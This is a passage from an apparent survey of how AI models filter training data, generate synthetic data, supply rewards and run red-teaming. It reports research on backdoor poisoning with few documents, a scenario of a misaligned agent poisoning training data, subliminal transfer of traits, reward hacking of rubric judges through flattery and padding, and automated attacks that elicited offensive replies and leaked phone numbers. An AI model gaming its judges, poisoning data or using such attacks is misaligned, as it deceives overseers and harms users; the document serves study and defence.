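Hacking skills have been harder to filter out than biology knowledge. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot removed security-related material before publishing the weights of the model, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot filtered the reinforcement learning tasks and the mid-training data, a selected mix used after the bulk of pretraining, but kept general coding work. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81%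 of tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering.

The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new training had added 57 points, and the removal reversed fewer than ten of them. One reason may be that the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained K3. Another may be that finding and exploiting a flaw draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. This makes hacking harder to filter out cleanly than facts about a pathogen.

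### Errors across a whole corpus

A bias in the rubric, or in how the large model applies it, affects the entire dataset, whereas one person's misjudgments affect only the pages that person reads. FineWeb-Edu has many more pages on education and history than FineWeb does, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it also predict Reddit posts and tweets in African American English less well.

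Some of the bias concerns style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave pages higher scores in all 26 subject areas when they were reworded to sound like Wikipedia. When people applied the original rubric by hand, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the large model's. The researchers had picked pages where style made the most difference, so the usual gap is probably smaller. But with a cut-off at 3 out of 5, even a half-point difference would change whether many pages are kept.

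Researchers have since applied the same rubric to other languages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used it to score 500,000 German pages. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used the rubric's scale and chose the model that would label Romanian pages by comparing candidates on 100 texts. People had scored 50 of these texts, and the other 50 were translated FineWeb-Edu pages that kept the English classifier's scores, so any quirks in those scores became part of the standard for choosing the Romanian labeling model.

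A filter's average accuracy is also a poor guide to the danger from planted text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of harmful documents needed to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, stayed nearly constant. This contradicts the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets safer. A filter could therefore have an excellent F1 score, raise every benchmark and still miss enough planted pages for an attack to work.

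Outsiders can't easily tell how the leading companies guard against this. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Pistillo and colleagues concluded from the companies' more recent disclosures, in November 2026, that AI agents were close to taking over the execution of AI research entirely, including the filtering of pretraining data. They warn that a misaligned agent could poison the data or the classifiers and so pass its misalignment on to the next model. If Souly and colleagues' result holds for larger models, the agent would not have to tamper with much of the text.

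## Synthetic training data

Since 2022, developers have increasingly used models to write training data as well as filter it, first examples for fine-tuning and then a large part of the pretraining text. People still supply some of the input in every method, ranging from whole web pages to little more than a scoring rule.

### Instructions from a few seeds

People used to write most of the requests and replies for fine-tuning. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write its own. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks with one example each, and a program then ran this loop:

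1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and prompt GPT-3 for new ones.
2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input and an answer. For classification tasks it writes the answer first, because otherwise it favours one class and produces mostly grammatical sentences.
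4. Discard instructions that closely resemble an existing one or fail simple checks, and add the rest to the pool.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 of them, each with an example, and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were correct. Fine-tuning on this data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, measured by word overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. Much of the gain probably came from learning to answer a request at all, since the original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should have.

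People had supplied the seeds, the prompts and the filtering rules. *REFINE-AF* (2025) still started from *Self-Instruct*'s 175 seed tasks.

By 2024 the approach had been used to train a large released model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training was synthetic. Mixtral, another company's model, wrote most of the prompts from lists of topics and keywords. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, but half of these were used to train the reward model that filtered and ranked the rest, so their influence was larger than their share of the data. NVIDIA also mixed in real requests from a public chat log. Mixtral's answers to these got lower helpfulness scores, so they seem to have been harder than the synthetic prompts.

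### Textbooks and rephrased pages

Microsoft's phi models brought synthetic text into pretraining in 2023, on the theory that a model learns more per token from clear, textbook-style explanations than from ordinary web pages. According to *It's All Training* (2026), phi-1.5, with only 1.3 billion parameters, learned mostly from synthetic textbooks and matched the benchmark scores of much larger models. But text written to a single template varies too little, and later phi models again included selected web pages.

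*It's All Training* describes SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset designed to be more varied. It starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. For each passage, a program randomly sets the question's type, difficulty and language, the kind of user, and other attributes, and a small model writes a question to match. A second model uses the passage to write the reasoning and the answer. One question in five has to lead to a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer confidently every time.

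A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, even after those models had extra fine-tuning on the answer format. The SYNTH model did worse than comparable released models on tests of broad web knowledge, which a few tens of thousands of articles can't cover. Wikipedia's editors had written the articles and picked out most of them as important. The researchers designed the tasks, and a stronger language model provided the examples from which the two smaller models learned to write.

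Rephrasing stays closer to its source. A model rewrites a web page, for example as questions and answers, in a more instructive tone, or without the padding. Because the facts are already on the page, the model doesn't need to know much, and the benefit of using a larger one diminishes above about 3 billion parameters. People supply the original pages, and a filter selects which ones to rephrase.

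This makes rephrasing practical on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-trillion-token training mix for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model. Over 8 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text.

Other disclosures are less exact. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports filtered and synthetic web text together, as about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. NVIDIA also generated questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks. In a test on a related model, these questions raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%. Accuracy on the broader MMLU-Pro rose only from 64.8% to 66.6%, so some of the GPQA gain may come from practice with that kind of question.

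For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a model translated English documents into twelve Indian languages, and automated checks decided which translations to keep. People reviewed only samples, to improve the prompts and the checks. Other developers can also train their models on such data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes most of its web data from NVIDIA's public datasets, repeats the synthetic and highest-quality parts several times, and leaves out the large medium-quality pools.

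OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish information about their training data, and Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* lists synthetic data among the items to document. But the two companies' first filings gave only general descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

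### Solutions that pass a check

More than two-fifths of the answers in *Self-Instruct*'s sample were wrong. In mathematics and programming, software can discard most wrong answers. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a model write its reasoning and an answer for each problem. If the answer matches the known one, the reasoning goes into the training set. If not, the model gets the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on everything they kept and use the improved model for the next round. People supply the problems, the correct answers and a few worked examples, but no longer write the reasoning for each problem.

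*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the verified part of a synthetic dataset was much better for training than unverified synthetic data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset.

STaR checks only the final answer, however, so bad reasoning can get through by luck. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a random guess passes one time in five. With ten guesses per question, at least one would pass on 89% of questions. A proof checker that examines every step doesn't have this weakness, but it only works on problems that someone has stated formally.

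### Tasks and environments

STaR still needs a supply of problems. Absolute Zero, from 2025, has one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them, while a Python interpreter runs the code to check that each puzzle is valid and each solution correct. The model's reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of its own attempts that succeed, except that puzzles it always or never solves earn nothing. A puzzle solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. This rule pushes the model towards puzzles it can only just solve. People supply the starting model, the interpreter, the types of puzzle and the reward rule, but no collection of problems.

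*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) generates whole research projects for training agents. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 machine-learning topics, and a program looked for a suitable public dataset for each, which left 914 topics. GPT-5 then wrote the task description, starter code and scoring script for each topic, and tried the task. If something broke, it used the error message to repair the code or started over. This produced 555 tasks that ran properly. GPT-5 attempted them many times, and the researchers used about 17,000 of its better attempts to fine-tune smaller models.

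On MLGym, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, the fine-tuned models improved by 5.7% to 9.1%, although for two of the three model sizes the gain was not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. People had written the software that runs the tasks and uploaded the datasets, but no person approved individual tasks. The automatic check required only that a task run without errors and return a finite score, so a scoring script that measured the wrong thing could pass. GPT-5 never beat the starter code on 195 of the 555 tasks, and it is hard to tell from that alone which of them were difficult and which were badly made.

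### Model collapse

Errors may build up when models are trained on text generated by earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned each later model on a dataset of the same size generated by the model before it. The later models were worse at predicting real text. Their output concentrated on text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also included some strange passages that the first model would never have produced. The damage was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

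A simple example shows how rare material gets lost. Take 1,000 documents, two of them about beekeeping, and imagine a model that learns the share of each topic perfectly. It writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 0.2% chance of being about beekeeping. The chance that none of them is comes to

(1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

If the next model is trained only on the new documents, a lost topic cannot come back. Beekeeping has about a 54% chance of being lost within five rounds and a 71% chance within ten. More common topics last longer. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

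Now suppose that each model trains on everything so far, including the original documents. The two on beekeeping are always there. The topic's share can still drift, but less each time, because the i-th batch is only 1/i of the pool. If sampling one batch adds a variance of v to the estimated share, the i-th batch now adds only v/i², so the total never exceeds

v (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6) v ≈ 1.64 v

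The table shows the approximate total, counting the original documents as the first batch. In the middle column, the synthetic dataset grows as fast as the pool but replaces the original documents.

| Rounds of generation | Replace all data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 v | 1.5 v | 1.25 v |
| 5 | 6 v | 2.45 v | 1.49 v |
| 10 | 11 v | 3.02 v | 1.56 v |

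Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained from scratch on short children's stories. When each generation's data replaced the last, the error on held-out stories rose, though more slowly if each new synthetic dataset was larger. When they kept all the data from earlier generations, the error stayed level or fell. They also proved that keeping all the data bounds the error for linear regression. In an image model, the error still rose slowly with all the data kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

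*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that mixing in real data doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This result is more pessimistic because it assumes the synthetic data has a systematic bias, whereas the model in the beekeeping example makes only random errors. Suppose a fifth of the training data comes from a model that writes about beekeeping half as often as people do. The next model will learn a beekeeping share of 0.18% instead of 0.2%, however much data it is trained on.

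Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 study with Gerstgrasser, argue that the most dramatic predictions assume that developers throw away all their real data. They still consider the loss of rare material a serious risk.

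The developers described above all keep real text in the mix, base the synthetic text on real documents, or discard answers that fail a check, instead of simply training on a predecessor's unfiltered output. They therefore have less reason to worry about random loss, as in the beekeeping example, than about a bias shared by billions of rewritten pages.

### Subliminal learning

Some biases pass from model to model through data that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, a system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher continues lists of random numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. The researchers then remove the system prompt and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite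 animal, the student often answers "cat". *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that misaligned behaviour can also pass from teacher to student.

Part of the explanation is that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose some earlier training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. To a first approximation its outputs shift by JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A student that takes a small step towards imitating those outputs changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

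Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the data is about. This argument doesn't carry over to a model with different weights, and it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by restricting the change to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the lowest setting, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. In their tests, the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 98% of the time under the system prompt used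 in its training, but only 1% of the time under another.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this in November. With the learning rate tuned separately for each LoRA rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. But the effect also grew with more data and with other ways of limiting how far a model can move from its starting point. With orders of magnitude more lists, even full fine-tuning passed on the preference, so avoiding LoRA is not a dependable safeguard.

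Later evidence better supports the finding that transfer requires a shared starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, and found no transfer. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. *Self-Instruct* and STaR meet the condition because both train a model on its own output. Rephrased pretraining data usually doesn't meet it, because the data is used to train a new model with random weights.

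In what researchers call phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference answers everyday requests in ordinary prose, and filters remove every answer that refers to the preference. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), the remaining text can still pass on the preference, even between model families such as Gemma and GPT. The text probably contains faint traces of the topic, because simple measures of word meaning could identify the preference in the same study.

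Traces of that kind don't seem to explain every case. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a model that preferred a particular animal paraphrase texts, and trained a student on only the faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the texts had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 when they contradicted the preference. The teacher and student were again the same model. The study suggests recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and blocks the transfer during fine-tuning without harming task performance. It tested the method on traits planted in a 7-billion-parameter model.

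## Feedback and reward from AI models

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for its own answers, rather than text another model has written for it to imitate. Until about 2022, these scores came mainly from human ratings. Language models and ordinary programs have since taken over much of the scoring.

### Human ratings and the reward model

A training run needs scores for far more answers than people can read, so developers use a reward model to supply them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained one for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer.

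The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to 1952. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 82%. Training uses the same −log p loss as pretraining, so the loss is 0.20 if the contractor preferred A and 1.70 if they preferred B.

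During reinforcement learning, a model was already assigning every score without a person checking each one. People still supplied the preferences used to train the reward model. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so these preferences were fairly noisy.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced some of those preferences with a model's. The Anthropic researchers started from an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would often go along with harmful requests, and proceeded as follows:

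1. The assistant answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It criticises its own answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrites the answer. It does this four times per prompt.
2. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. A second model reads both along with a principle, for example one that asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label.
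4. The researchers train a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the model from step 2 against that reward model.

People wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and they made all the helpfulness comparisons. A model wrote the other 140,335 provocative prompts. The researchers chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should eventually revise them.

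Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harmlessness, and similarly helpful. The comparison was a little unfair to the model trained on human ratings, because its raters had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", whereas the crowdworkers judging the final models had instructions to prefer answers that explained the objection.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. For the largest models, asking for a rewrite without a critique made no noticeable difference.

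### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two sources of labels directly. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning, using either human preference labels or labels from a much larger PaLM 2. The baseline had no reinforcement learning. Human evaluators, who ranked the outputs, preferred the first model in each row at these rates:

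| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. In a separate test of harmlessness, evaluators rated as harmless 88% of answers from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Both kinds of feedback made answers longer, which can sway evaluators, but both models still beat the baseline after the researchers corrected for length.

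The labeling model's choice depended partly on which answer came first, especially when the model was small. To reduce this bias, Lee and colleagues asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results.

The researchers also tried training without a reward model. A reward model becomes less accurate during training because it learned from the answers of an earlier version of the model, and the newer answers look increasingly different. Instead, a language model rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the language model gave each one. If it gives a 20% chance to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the average is 7.1. Evaluators preferred the trained model's output to the baseline's for 74% of summaries and 66% of dialogues. In the dialogue test, the model giving the ratings and the model being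 trained started out as the same model.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a loop. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The researchers fine-tuned it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, and the improved model wrote and scored the answers in the next round. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. People had supplied 3,200 example conversations and the rankings used to build 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. The loop did not improve the model's mathematics or logical reasoning, and the researchers suspected that it mainly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew.

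### Rules and specifications

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge a lot of discretion. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the reward becomes

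total reward = r + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

where r comes from a reward model trained on helpfulness and the wᵢ are weights. Part of the motivation was that human ratings are hard to correct. Some annotators ranking replies about self-harm had favoured those with a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing an error like that often means collecting the ratings again.

The researchers hand-labelled 518 answers to tune the grader's prompts, whereas Sparrow, an earlier system with written rules, had needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. On an F1 score that combines safety with usefulness, the new method reached 97.1, against 91.7 for human safety feedback and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. The human feedback had made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The method needs a capable grader, so it would not have worked much earlier. The smallest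 model the researchers tried judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

Later that year, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described the safety training of its o-series reasoning models. A model receives a prompt and the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety specification, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model, also given the specification, scores the results, and the best ones become fine-tuning data, with the specification removed from the prompt. The same reward model then supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. People wrote the specification but labeled no answers for training. The model also learns the text of the rules and how to reason about them, whereas Constitutional AI used its principles only to produce labels.

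thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, objects that the process uses a model to judge its own outputs, so a mistake in the starting conditions could become entrenched. People do check the finished model, but such a check catches only the problems that people can recognise. The post nevertheless considers the method a good way to make a model follow a content policy and resist attempts to trick it.

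### Verifiers for mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, verifiers rather than language models took over much of the scoring. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's approach. Where possible, the model being trained must give its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, and a program compares this with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code on test cases. A reward model scores creative writing and answers whose wording can vary.

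DeepSeek preferred rules because they resist manipulation. For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published a month later, it used no learned reward models because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. A learned judge makes some errors, and a model in a long training run tries so many answers that it tends to find them. A confident tone or an extra page of explanation cannot raise the score when a program checks a number against the solution.

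A verifier can still have loopholes. For example, a program might pass by simply returning the outputs that the tests expect. Someone also has to supply the problems, solutions and tests. But the scoring itself needs neither people nor a language model, which puts it at level 0 on Epoch's scale.

### Rubrics

Most requests have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. A judge model marks each criterion cⱼ as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share:

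r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. The rubric might reward an answer for recommending urgent care (essential, weight 1.0), asking about other symptoms (important, 0.7), mentioning possible causes (optional, 0.3) and avoiding a firm diagnosis (a pitfall, 0.9). An answer that does everything except ask about symptoms earns 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76.

In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall rating. This version did best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained with a judge that had no rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so the models could have scored higher by giving answers that merely suited that judge. The gain on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test,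 was about 7%.

Developers have since used rubrics to train major models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models from post-training. Verifiers still score tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the model in training grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which training a model with verifiers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

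### Learning to please the judge

Constitutional AI had already shown how models exploit a reward learned from AI feedback. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the ways models exploit AI judges. It proposes planting known biases in a judge to study how models discover them during training.

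Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem for rubrics. Some of them had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. A judge may favour answers in its own style, so they checked each training judge against a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and counted how many of these all three panel members rejected:

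| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the model appeared by the end to be learning mostly how to get undeserved credit. In about a third of its errors, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion that required several things. In another third, it credited something that the answer only implied, and in the rest it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

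A better judge does not fix a bad rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly gave points for what an answer included, and no criterion had a negative weight, so a longer answer with more claims could score higher.

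In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues followed the process over 600 training steps. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the stronger judge had only been stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would have been lower throughout but would have kept rising with the training judge's.

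Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. For the largest model they tested (8 billion parameters), ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the remedy slows the gaming but doesn't stop it. A variant ignores similar criteria as a group. If three criteria are nearly the same and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored 12.5% of the time when chosen independently, but 50% of the time when grouped.

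Another option is to stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. That gap narrowed as the model learned the rubric's requirements, and was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead uses ordinary programs to check as many criteria as possible, and gives the judge only the material it needs to assess each of the others.

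Stronger judges are the obvious remedy, but the one in *Rubric Dropout* cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is too expensive for scoring every answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. This probably depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes tend to average out over many answers, but if the model can deliberately trigger a mistake that raises its score, training rewards it for learning to do so.

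### From rating answers to writing criteria

In 2022, OpenAI's contractors spent much of their time reading and ranking answers. Experts now also write down what a good answer contains, as the physicians did for HealthBench. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from subject-matter experts to guide rubrics for training agents. People also still check the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human graders and found F1 scores of 79% to 81%, roughly the level at which human graders match one another. *DeepSeek-V4* also mentions human annotations, but only a minimal set.

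Written criteria are easier to revise than ratings. When Bai and colleagues found that their models overreacted to harmful prompts, they reworded some of the principles and generated new labels, and behaviour seemed to improve. But as with data filters, one flawed criterion can affect everything the judge grades with it. Rubrics for individual prompts limit a flaw's effect to one prompt, but a training set needs thousands of them, and writing them takes a lot of expert time.

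So models write many of the rubrics as well. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with several kinds of reward and compared their HealthBench scores:

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

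A model could apparently replace the physicians as the writer of rubrics if it had a good reference answer to work from. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) examines questions that the available evidence can't settle, where an honest answer has to admit that. It tests whether model-written rubrics score dishonest answers higher than an honest one. For instance, a rubric that awards points for specific findings would train a model to invent them.

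## Automated red-teaming and model-written evaluations

Models have also taken over much of red-teaming and evaluation. Until 2022, people thought up most of the prompts and read most of the replies.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes manual red-teaming at Anthropic, where people made 38,961 attacks on models of 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The attacks drew out replies ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical content. Larger models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones, so people needed more effort to find each failure. Three other kinds of model showed no such trend.

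### Attacker, target and classifier

Earlier that year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used a model to write the attacks. The attacker model generated questions, the target model generated replies, and a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The attacker was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and the target was a chatbot based on it. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots, so its standard of offensiveness still came from people.

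In the simplest version, the researchers gave the attacker the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list. They collected 500,000 different questions, and the classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) offensive. Only about 2% of the questions were offensive themselves.

The researchers then used these failures to find more. One method put five earlier questions in the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the score of the question's answer. A question whose answer scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose answer scored 0.1. Another method trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to raise r, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the questions got an offensive answer.

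The loop can also find other harms if a different check replaces the classifier. A short program looked for answers that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data and found 1,709, of which 821 contained a passage that occurred only once in the training text. Another program checked the answers to 100,000 questions that asked for phone numbers. It found numbers in 3,206 answers, including a hospital's number that the chatbot gave as its own.

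Some failures suggested a fix. For example, one offensive joke that the chatbot told repeatedly appeared 546 times in the training data, and a developer could delete those copies.

### Rewarding variety

The most successful attacker had learned little beyond one trick. 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it worked so often. An attacker rewarded for success has little reason to stop using a trick that works, even though the developer gains almost nothing from more examples of a known weakness.

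Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the job in two. At OpenAI, they first had a language model produce thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether an answer had met it. Models do this easily, since the goals only need to be varied. The researchers then trained an attacker to write prompts that achieve the goals, giving it several attempts at each and showing it what it had already tried. The reward is a product:

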